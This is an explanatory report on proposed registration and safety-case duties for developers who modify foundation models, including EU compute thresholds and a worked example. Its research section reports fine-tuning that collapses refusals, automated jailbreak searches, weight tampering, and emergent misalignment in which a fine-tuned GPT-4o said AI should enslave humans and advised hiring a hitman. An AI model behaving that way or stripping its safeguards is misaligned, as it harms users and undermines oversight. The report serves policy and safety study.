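# Registration and safety-case duties for developers who modify AI models

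## Who modifies AI models and what the two proposed duties are

Registration and safety-case duties are proposed rules for developers who modify AI models that another organisation trained. The developer would have to tell a public authority what it had changed, then show either that the change had not made the model unacceptably risky or that it had dealt with the added risk. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed the duties in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, mainly with the EU and the UK in mind.

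The models concerned are foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The EU's legal term, "general-purpose AI model", means much the same thing.

### From the original developer to the user

The original developer of a foundation model is the organisation that trains it, which much of the literature calls the "upstream developer". Meta is the original developer of the Llama models and OpenAI of the GPT models. Users are at the other end of the supply chain and may be businesses or private people, such as a bank's analysts or a patient with a question about a prescription.

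A downstream developer is anyone who modifies a foundation model that another organisation trained. Williams and colleagues give as examples Meditron, a medical model built from Llama, and Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. They acknowledge that the term has no generally accepted definition, and they deliberately defined it broadly enough to include hobbyists, university labs, start-ups, multinationals and people who mean harm. Their definition excludes companies that put a model on their website without changing it, and original developers that continue training their own models.

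Nobody has a good count of downstream developers, but there are counts of the models they produce. Hugging Face (2026), the company that runs the largest public library of models, reported more than 2 million public models in March 2026. More than 113,000 of them derived from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. By August there were 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones appearing every day, according to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives. Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a derivative, since Hugging Face's own March figure rises above 200,000 if it includes every model with a Qwen tag.

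Most of these models have hardly any users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, excluded every model with fewer than 200 downloads. That removed more than half of the 1.88 million models then on the site, but the rest still accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. Public libraries also don't include modifications that companies make privately. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify OpenAI's models, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023, though presumably many customers modified nothing.

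The chain can have more than three links. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces the "family trees" of models on Hugging Face. In one example, IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives over five generations. Other developers had made only 18 of these directly from IBM's model, and the remaining 128 all descended from just two of the 18. So a downstream developer often starts from a model that another downstream developer has already changed, and may be several steps away from the organisation that trained the original.

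### Open weights and access through an interface

A downstream developer's options depend heavily on how it gets access to the model. A model's weights, also called its parameters, are the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. Some original developers publish the weights, and anyone can then download these open-weight models, run them on their own machines and change them. Others keep the weights private, and outsiders use their models through a chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on the provider's computers.

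A customer can often fine-tune a closed model too, through its provider. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the customer prepares the training data and the provider trains the model on its own infrastructure, normally for a fee that depends on the volume of data. The provider then hosts the modified model and charges again for its use. This lets the original developer inspect the data, watch how the customer uses the model and cut off access. It can't do this when someone else runs a copy of the weights on their own hardware.

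Williams and colleagues add that people who hold the weights can usually make deeper changes. These people may also be better able to find and fix any risks their changes create, since a developer working through an API sees only what the provider makes visible.

A developer who has a model's weights may not know how it was made. Longpre and colleagues use "open source" in a strict sense, which requires openness about the training data as well as the weights. Models that disclosed their training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

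### Kinds of modification

A modification is any change to a model's weights, or to the software and tools around it, that alters what it does. The main kinds are these:

| Modification | What the developer does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further, usually on a much smaller dataset than the original one | The weights |
| Adapter | Trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones as they were | Extra weights join the old ones |
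| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models into one | The weights |
| Quantization, a form of compression | Stores each weight less precisely, so that the model needs less memory | The precision of the weights |
| Tool use | Gives the model a web browser, a search engine or a way to run code, sometimes with training in how to use it | The surrounding software, and sometimes the weights |
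| Scaffolding | Writes software that gives the model memory or a sequence of steps, or passes work between several copies of it | The surrounding software |
| Solution choice | Has the model produce several answers and picks the best, for instance with a second model as judge | The surrounding software |

The last column matters because much regulation treats models and systems separately. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed how laws, standards and academic papers use the two words and found the boundary between them very unclear. They propose defining a model as the trained parameters and the architecture (the design that fixes how the parameters work together). A system is then the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, fine-tuning changes the model, while scaffolding changes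 only the system. Williams and colleagues count both as downstream modification.

They also count prompting, or steering a model through the wording of its instructions. This is hard to reconcile with excluding people who use a model unchanged, since every user writes prompts. Instructions that a developer builds permanently into a product are easier to count as a modification.

Developers combine these methods. Someone might fine-tune an open-weight model, quantize the result to fit on a cheaper machine, and then add scaffolding that lets it use a browser. On Hugging Face, fine-tunes are much more likely than adapters or quantized versions to be the basis for further models, and merges are much rarer than the other types. A merge has at least two parent models, so it may have more than one original developer.

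### An example: the security firm

Williams and colleagues briefly mention a cyber security firm that modifies a foundation model to make it better at defence. A more detailed version of this example, with invented figures, illustrates the scale of a typical modification.

The firm wants a model that finds flaws in software. It downloads an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, which the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of its own data. The firm's purpose is legitimate, although an attacker would value the same skill.

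Regulators often measure training in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. A common rule of thumb puts the total for a training run at six operations per parameter per token:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Two of the six operations go into running each token through the model. The other four go into working out how to adjust the weights. For the security firm's model this gives:

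- original training: 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- the firm's fine-tuning: 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The fine-tuning takes 1/150,000 as much computation as the original training. These figures assume that the model uses every parameter for every token and that the firm goes through its data once. Many recent large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which would lower both totals but leave the ratio about the same.

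For comparison, the EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. Its provider then has extra duties, such as assessing that risk and reporting serious incidents. The original model in the example used 3.6 times the threshold, and the firm's own contribution is about one 40,000th of it.

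### The two duties

The duties would apply only to some downstream developers, roughly those who modify an already regulated model and either knowingly make significant changes to its safeguards or have other reason to think the risk may have become unacceptable.

Such a developer would first have to register with the relevant authority and provide information about the model it modified, the modifications it made, and what it intends to do with the model.

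The second duty concerns safety cases. Williams and colleagues use the term to mean a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. For an AI model, the argument might be that the model lacks a certain dangerous ability, or that safeguards would stop the ability from doing harm.

Under the second duty, the developer would have to demonstrate one of two things:

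1. The modifications do not increase risk to unacceptable levels. The developer could do this, for example, by showing that they "do not materially change the original's safety case".
2. The developer has put measures in place that effectively mitigate the risk. The examples here are additional safeguards and confining the model's use to a restricted environment.

The appeal to the original safety case and the restricted environment are examples, so a developer could meet the duty in some other way. The first branch also allows some increase in risk, as long as the risk stays below an unacceptable level. Williams and colleagues do not define "materially", but a sensible reading is that a safety case is materially unchanged if its conclusion still holds, with adequate evidence, after the modification. They also do not say whether the developer must wait for the authority's agreement before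 using the model.

If the duties covered the security firm, it would name the 400-billion-parameter model in the register, describe the fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, and give the intended use as finding software flaws. The firm could then try to show that the original developer's safety arguments still held after the fine-tuning. Or it could accept that the risk had increased and limit it, for instance by keeping the model on a closed network that only its own analysts could use.

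Williams and colleagues chose these two duties from a longer list. They also considered requiring downstream developers to keep technical documentation up to date, report incidents, adopt internal policies, or produce a complete safety case for the modified model. The safety-case duty they chose requires less than a complete case, because downstream developers can rely on the one the original developer has already made.

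They describe the duties as a sketch and say more research is needed before anyone can be confident in the approach. They also put these duties last in their order of priorities. They recommend that governments start with voluntary guidance for both original and downstream developers. When governments regulate original developers, the rules should require those developers to take account of how others might modify their models. Meanwhile, governments should monitor cases of harm and find out whether modified models were involved. If enough harm came from modified models despite the guidance and the rules on original developers, the case for placing duties on downstream developers would be stronger.

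### Whether any government has adopted them

No government appears to have adopted or formally proposed this pair of duties as of late 2026. The nearest equivalents are in the EU, where a developer who modifies a model can legally become a provider, the party responsible for a product placed on the market under its name. The AI Act recognizes that developers can modify or fine-tune general-purpose models into new models, which implies that some of these developers could have a provider's duties. The EU's AI Office has indicated that it expects very few to have them.

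A similar rule covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes uses such as hiring and medical devices. Anyone who substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes its provider, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains, and the initial provider must, where relevant, tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes. Retraining does not count as a substantial modification if it was already planned for in the system's initial assessment. That exception resembles the "materially unchanged" branch, since both allow an earlier assessment to keep covering a changed product. But the general mechanism is different because the modifier takes on all of a provider's duties. The duties for high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027.

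American laws focus on original developers. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for the most powerful models, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) described the Illinois bill, when it passed the state senate, as targeting developers with revenues above $500 million and adding third-party audits. A small firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model would fall far below that revenue threshold.

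Two drafts in Congress have the same focus. The Great American AI Act, drafted by two House members, would make developers publish their plans for catastrophic risk and submit to independent audits, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither account mentions a register of modifications or a duty to show that an earlier safety case still holds. Rules closer to these duties could still exist in the detailed text of a state law, or in the UK, China or South Korea.

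## How modifying a model changes its risks

Modifying a model can make it riskier by weakening its safeguards or by adding to what it can do. Williams and colleagues point out that developers can cause either effect without meaning to.

Researchers usually measure safeguards by sending a model harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. They measure capability by giving it problems with known answers. Assessing a model's risk requires both tests, because a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests is more dangerous if its answers are correct.

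### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data isn't meant to remove them. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over public collections of ordinary requests and helpful answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5. After training on the Alpaca dataset, the share of responses with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Training on a second dataset, Dolly, weakened safety somewhat less. Safety declined most consistently in categories that included malware and fraud.

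More recent work finds the same weakness in newer models. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report that refusals can collapse after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, while general ability declines mildly. On their account, fine-tuning disrupts a narrow pathway between the model's internal representation of harm and its output but leaves the representation intact, which would explain why a few safety examples are enough to restore refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several competing explanations, including that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a response, or that it depends on a small share of the parameters.

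Fine-tuning a model for one task can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, and a developer who tests only that task could easily miss the change. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant made by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The model's refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%.

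### Medical and legal models

Medicine has attracted more of this research than other professions, and the results are inconsistent. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) put 1,100 high-risk medical questions, on subjects such as overdoses and covert poisoning, to 15 models and had GPT-5 judge the answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe content in 1.6% of cases, compared with 61.2% for UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1. The share of answers with concrete harmful guidance rose from 1.5% to 47.5%, so most of UltraMedical's unsafe answers were also usable. But a different medical fine-tune of the same Llama model reached only 4.8%. Medical training evidently doesn't determine the outcome by itself, and the choice of data and training method must matter a great deal.

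UltraMedical appeared safer than its general counterparts in a different test. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with general counterparts by having them control a simulated hospital robot and giving them 270 harmful commands, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Seven of the medical models violated medical ethics less often than their counterparts. The average difference favoured the medical models by about three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

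The models' starting points probably explain part of the conflict. Every Llama model in the robot study broke the ethical rules in more than 60% of cases, so fine-tuning had few refusals left to remove. In the study by Li and colleagues, Llama refused almost perfectly at the start, so its refusal rate could drop much further.

Comparisons of a model with its own fine-tuned version are the most informative. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, includes two such comparisons, both based on Alibaba's Qwen3. Medical fine-tuning lowered the safety score from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model's score fell more, but two comparisons are too few to establish a trend.

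Modifying a model can worsen more than its refusals. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a medical fine-tune, using pairs of cases that differed in the patient's demographic details. The original model gave biased judgments in 6 of 40 pairs and the fine-tune in 13. That difference alone is not statistically significant by conventional standards, but the fine-tune also did worse on every other safety measure in the study.

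The evidence on law and finance is thinner. *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models against principles from professional codes in law, finance and medicine. Strong general models met basic expectations, but specialised ones often failed. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, since a specialised model may have started from a weaker original.

### Fine-tuning that left safety intact

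Some fine-tuning does little harm to safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, criticise earlier experiments for choosing their training settings arbitrarily. A real developer would keep adjusting the training until the model was good at its task. So they fine-tuned four small models with adapters on tasks with checkable answers, and selected the version of each with the best accuracy. They then asked 1,840 harmful questions and had Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, judge the responses. For a set of 10,000 science questions the results were:

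| Model | Science accuracy, before → after | Harmful responses, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.1% → 55.4% | 9.4% → 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.1% → 74.1% | 5.1% → 3.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.5% → 75.3% | 27.0% → 14.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.7% → 77.7% | 6.8% → 5.7% |

Across the tasks, safety generally worsened during the first or second pass through the data and then recovered. By the fifth and last pass, only the smallest model was less safe on average than at the start. Nobody has yet explained the recovery, but it may be part of the reason these results differ from those of 2023, because Qi and colleagues normally stopped after one pass. They also changed all of Llama's weights, whereas the Canadian team trained adapters.

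The same study gives reasons to distrust safety scores, whether they suggest a model has become safer or less safe. After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B often responded to harmful questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless responses unsafe. The resulting harmfulness rate of 48.7% mostly reflects Llama Guard's errors. Scores also depend on which questions are used. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another, so a developer could honestly report either result.

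In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a medical version of Llama 2 a hundred plainly worded harmful requests, and it refused them all. An automated search for wording that gets past refusals still succeeded 31% of the time.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

A modified model can still refuse harmful requests while its other behaviour gets worse. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, and it gave "misaligned" answers 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or suggesting that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a hitman. The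 original GPT-4o never did this. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero with weaker models. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

In their control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce similar misbehaviour, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for teaching purposes. They therefore hypothesised that the model picks up on the apparent intent behind the answers. They also fine-tuned other models to comply with harmful requests. Those models complied but did not misbehave broadly, while the insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests, so a test of refusals would have missed the problem.

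In later experiments, training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips on extreme sports also produced the effect, with misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that such rates depend heavily on the questions. Most of the experiments used synthetic data that was deliberately made bad, so it is unclear how often a well-meaning developer would run into the problem. In one follow-up that used incorrect answers written by people, the model did become broadly misaligned, but mostly in step with becoming incoherent, which makes the problem easier to catch.

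Inspecting the training data won't always reveal the risks of a modification. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on insecure code and then wrote sequences of numbers. The experimenters removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still pass on the first model's misalignment, even though a reviewer would have found only numbers in the dataset.

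Researchers have made some progress in preventing fine-tuning from causing broad misalignment. The work on persona subspaces identifies a pattern of internal activity that already exists in the original model. Suppressing this pattern throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. Editing the weights after fine-tuning left the tendency toward misalignment in place.

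Methods for measuring the effects of fine-tuning are improving. Testing only the modified model doesn't separate these effects from the original model's behaviour, so *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures the change from the original on eight kinds of misbehaviour. It pairs each harmful fine-tune with a harmless one and reports refusals and capability separately.

### Repairs and tamper-resistant safeguards

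Weakened refusals often take little work to repair. *SafeTune* describes a simple adjustment to the weights that raised the clinical assistant's refusal rate from 57.5% to 72.0% in about three seconds, with almost no loss of medical accuracy. A more selective method, which blends weights layer by layer, restored more refusals in under five seconds. Chhabra and colleagues copied a pattern associated with refusal from the original Llama 2 into its medical version, and the automated attack's success rate fell from 31% to 4%.

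But a repair is also a modification and can go wrong. In a separate run, an overly strong version of the simple adjustment to the clinical assistant cut refusals to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried SafeLoRA, a popular method for keeping fine-tuning from damaging safety. On the science questions, the safest version of Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses 3.3% of the time instead of 3.6%, but its accuracy fell by six points. Qwen3-8B became less accurate and less safe.

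All these repairs depend on the developer wanting to make them. Anyone who has a model's weights can also deliberately remove its safeguards, at low cost and with little loss of ability.

Original developers would therefore like to build safeguards that survive whatever others do to the weights, but nobody has managed this yet. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with special defences, and found every one vulnerable. No defence withstood the full range of tests while leaving the model useful. One reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning but made almost no difference against deliberate tampering. Another reduced the model's general ability substantially before any tampering. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but the two larger ones in a preliminary test looked no more resistant.

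Those defences were all meant to make refusals last. The alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that a modification can expose less. Hossain and colleagues did not study that approach.

### Added capability

The best-known attempt to measure how much modifications add to a model's abilities dates from 2023. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare improvements on very different tests. They asked how much extra training would have produced the same improvement, and called the answer the compute-equivalent gain:

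compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the computation used to train the original model, and C′ is the computation needed to train an unmodified model that performs as well as the modified one. Toolformer, for example, was a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation as training the original model, so the gain from the tools was more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the computation used in the original training.

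Some of their other estimates are:

| Enhancement | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a web browser | Over 13 on question answering | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Scaffolding that turns the model into an agent | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times higher |
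| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training computation. The security firm's fine-tuning, in the last row of the table, is an exception. It used about 0.0007% of the original computation, which would be less than any in the review. This complicates rules that use training computation to decide who is covered.

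Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. The gains they estimated are mostly narrow, whereas extra training tends to improve a model on all kinds of tasks. For example, a model with a calculator may do arithmetic as well as one that took 20 times the computation to train, but be no better at anything else. If a modified model is expensive to run, that would deter a company with millions of users but not someone who needs the model to succeed only once.

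More recently, Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models using a single rented GPU for each run, and accuracy on the science questions rose by 26 to 54 percentage points. Some of that improvement probably came from learning the expected answer format. The original Llama-3.2-1B scored 19% on another set of questions, most of which had four options, so guessing should give about 25%. The researchers think differences in answer format could have made the models look worse than they were.

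These examples show that small changes can have large effects on narrow skills. None of them tested dangerous abilities, but the same seems likely to hold for finding software flaws or planning chemical synthesis. Davidson and colleagues mention a system that connected a model to laboratory robots for synthesizing chemicals. They suggest that protective measures should take effect well before a model becomes dangerously capable, to leave a margin for the capabilities that later enhancements might add.

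Changes outside the weights can also affect safeguards. Nakao and Takemoto extended the instructions of the 17 least safe models in their study with two short reminders to behave responsibly. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. But one model, Google's medical MedGemma 4B, went from refusing 7.0% of harmless commands to 96.3%, which made it useless as a hospital assistant. Giving a model documents to consult can also change its safety, according to work that Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite. The results for fine-tuning may not apply to quantization and merging.

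### The record of real harm

All of this evidence comes from tests. Very little public evidence links real-world harm to a specific modification. Sexual imagery is the area where a government has gone furthest in treating modified models as a problem in themselves. According to Williams and colleagues, the UK's Crime and Policing Bill would make it an offence to deal in AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. The bill is a sign of official concern, but it does not show how many cases there have been.

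The shortage of traced cases is weak evidence that harm is rare, because tracing is so difficult. To begin with, the original model might have done the same thing. The results of Li and colleagues give a sense of how much this matters. Suppose that a fine-tuned model fails on every question that the original failed on, plus some new ones. Then the fine-tuning is responsible for this share of the unsafe answers:

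(rate after − rate before) / rate after

For UltraMedical, the share of unsafe answers attributable to the modification is (61.2 − 1.6) / 61.2, or about 97%, so an investigator could blame the modification with some confidence. Li and colleagues also tested a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, whose rate of unsafe answers rose from 20.7% to 26.9%. Its share is only 23%, and the original model would have given most of the unsafe answers anyway.

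Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that most tools for explaining a model's behaviour examine one version at a time. Such a tool can identify what causes an answer, but not whether that cause was present before the modification. Newer tools can find where two versions differ, but according to Ciaperoni and colleagues, they still don't fully explain how a particular modification changed the model's behaviour.

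An investigator would also need to know which versions to compare. This is hard when a model is several generations away from the original or a company modified it in private. If the harmful output came from a copy on somebody's own computer, there may be no record of the conversation, and the victim may never learn that a model was involved.

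## Which modifications would bring a developer under the duties

Hundreds of thousands of modified models exist, and most have few users and pose no unusual risk. Williams and colleagues would ideally cover a downstream developer only if two conditions hold. First, the modification must have raised risk to an unacceptable level, or be likely enough to have done so. Second, a duty on this developer must meaningfully reduce the risk beyond what the original developer's duties achieve.

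A regulator can't apply these conditions directly, because it would have to assess every modified model to find out which ones needed assessing. It needs criteria that are easier to check. Williams and colleagues say these criteria should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure and difficult to game, without covering too many developers. No single criterion they examined meets all these requirements, so they combine several into a test.

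### The three questions

The proposed test asks:

1. Is the original model already regulated?
2. Has the developer significantly altered the model's safeguards, either intentionally or knowingly?
3. Does the developer have other reasons to believe that the modification could have led to unacceptable risk?

The duties apply if the original model is regulated and the answer to at least one of the other questions is yes.

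The duties would apply only to developers who modify a model that the existing regime already covers. Williams and colleagues want the duties to reinforce the rules on original developers, not to extend regulation to models that would otherwise escape it. They accept that a weaker model, which would stay outside the regime however much someone improved it, could in theory become unacceptably risky. Suppose that a regime covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and that a developer modifies one trained with half as much. Tools with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 would make it perform, on some tasks, like a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the duties would still not apply.

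The safeguards question is aimed at people who disable or bypass protections against known risks, however much computation they use. Original developers usually forbid this in their terms of use, but a regulator can't enforce a private contract, and Williams and colleagues think the regulator should be able to act directly. Nobody has defined "significantly", which could mean anything from a drop of a few points on a refusal test to the loss of a whole category of refusals.

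Williams and colleagues suggest a possible exemption from the safeguards question if the original developer has shown that the model can't pose unacceptable risk even without its safeguards. Removing safeguards from such a model would not matter much. But the original developer's evidence concerns the unmodified model, so a modification that also adds dangerous skills could make that evidence out of date. The question about other reasons would have to cover that case. Fewer models are likely to qualify as models become more capable.

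### Warning signs

The question about other reasons is a "backstop" for modifications that increase risk without removing safeguards. To make it less vague, regulators could publish conditions that indicate when risk may be unacceptable. Williams and colleagues give these examples:

- The original developer has explicitly warned that this kind of modification could lead to unacceptable risk.
- The modified model is significantly more capable than the original on tasks used in high-risk domains.
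- The modification used a substantial amount of computation.

They don't say whether one of these signs would be enough. The sign about warnings depends on how original developers behave. A company worried about its own liability might warn against almost everything, which would give every downstream developer reason to believe something could be wrong.

For computation, they suggest starting with a very high threshold, such as 10% of the one that brings original developers into the regime, to avoid expanding the regime too far at first. If the original threshold were the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, a modification would count as substantial from 10²⁴ FLOP. They admit that the assumption behind this, that heavy use of computation is a good sign of large capability gains, needs more work. Some developers can't measure their computation accurately, and for them the amount of fine-tuning data might be a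 workable substitute.

The same paper lists other criteria that a regulator could use, including these:

| Criterion | Attraction | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's revenue or number of staff | Easy to measure | A poor guide to risk |
| Control over the model's weights | Picks out developers who may be better able to reduce risk | Misses changes made through an API and may seem unfair to open-weight models |
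| Amount of fine-tuning data | Easy to measure | Misses small datasets that remove safeguards |
| Training on data about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Aims at training that is more likely to increase some risks | Hard to separate from general biology |
| Higher cost of running the model | Probably a good proxy for some risks | Applies only to some modifications |
| Compute-equivalent gain | Puts improvements in capability on a single scale | Difficult to measure and interpret |

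A developer can work out how much computation, data and money a modification will need before starting, but these are weak guides to risk. Capability gains are a better guide, and the developer learns about them only after modifying the model. Any rule based on capability gains therefore has to allow for developers who find out afterwards that the duties apply to them.

Williams and colleagues also list a criterion that would cover a developer if the conditions under which the original developer made its safety case no longer hold. This fits the purpose of the duties very well, but it is nearly circular, because a developer would need to do much of the work that the safety-case duty involves to find out whether the duty applied.

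### The EU's one-third rule

EU law uses computation more heavily. The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill the gap. Modifying a model makes someone a provider only when it significantly alters how general or capable the model is, or how much systemic risk it poses. As an indication of such a change, the Commission uses this criterion:

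computation used for the modification > ⅓ × computation used to train the original model

The rule of thumb for training computation, which the guidelines also use, is 6 × parameters × tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters as it was, so the parameters cancel out and the criterion becomes a comparison of data:

tokens used for fine-tuning > ⅓ × tokens used for the original training

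The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same fine-tuning data takes more computation on a large model than on a small one, so a fixed threshold would treat the two differently. It also expects that a change large enough to meet the threshold would involve a lot of new data, and that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the change's effect on systemic risk.

Original developers often keep their training details private. If a modifier can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold:

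- about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, which is a third of 10²⁵
- about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models, which is a third of the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission uses to identify a general-purpose model

If a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, one third of its actual training computation is above the first of these figures. A modifier who can't find out how much computation was used to train the model therefore normally faces a stricter limit than one who can.

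The Commission expected few modifications to meet the criterion in 2025 and called it "primarily forward-looking". The status of modifications below the threshold is less clear. The guidelines treat computation only as an indication, so a modification that used little computation but significantly changed systemic risk could presumably still make someone a provider. The Commission's published answers to common questions are firmer, and say that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computation. A developer who read only the answers would conclude that modifications below that threshold are always exempt. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

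Purely diagnostic work, such as testing a model for safety, doesn't count toward the total computation. For models with systemic risk, generating private synthetic training data does count, even if the developer discards the data. When someone merges models, the European Commission adds up the computation that went into all the combined weights. If that rule also applies to modifications, a person could merge two large models on a rented machine in an afternoon and be counted as using far more than a third of the original computation. The guidelines don't address this case.

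When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, it may be unclear whether the customer or the original provider is modifying it. The Commission would decide case by case, and control over the weights may be an important factor. That factor would tend to make the original provider responsible, because the customer never holds the weights.

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the full duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The modifier can argue that the model lacks the capabilities that create systemic risk, but not that existing safeguards already deal with them. The exemption that Williams and colleagues suggest also depends on what the model could do without its safeguards.

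The European Commission has promised to review the guidelines when necessary, but it does not appear to have revised them. Its web page dates them 18 July 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, a law-firm update from August 2026, mentions guidelines of 18 July 2026, which are probably the same document with the wrong year.

### The security firm's position

The security firm's fine-tuning took 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the original training. Each fine-tuning token costs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) = 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP on a model with 400 billion parameters, so it's easy to work out how much data the firm would need to reach each threshold:

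| Threshold | FLOP | Tokens needed | How far below it the firm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: a third of the original training | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 5 trillion | 50,000 times |
| EU fallback, if the firm can't estimate the original figure | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 trillion | 14,000 times |
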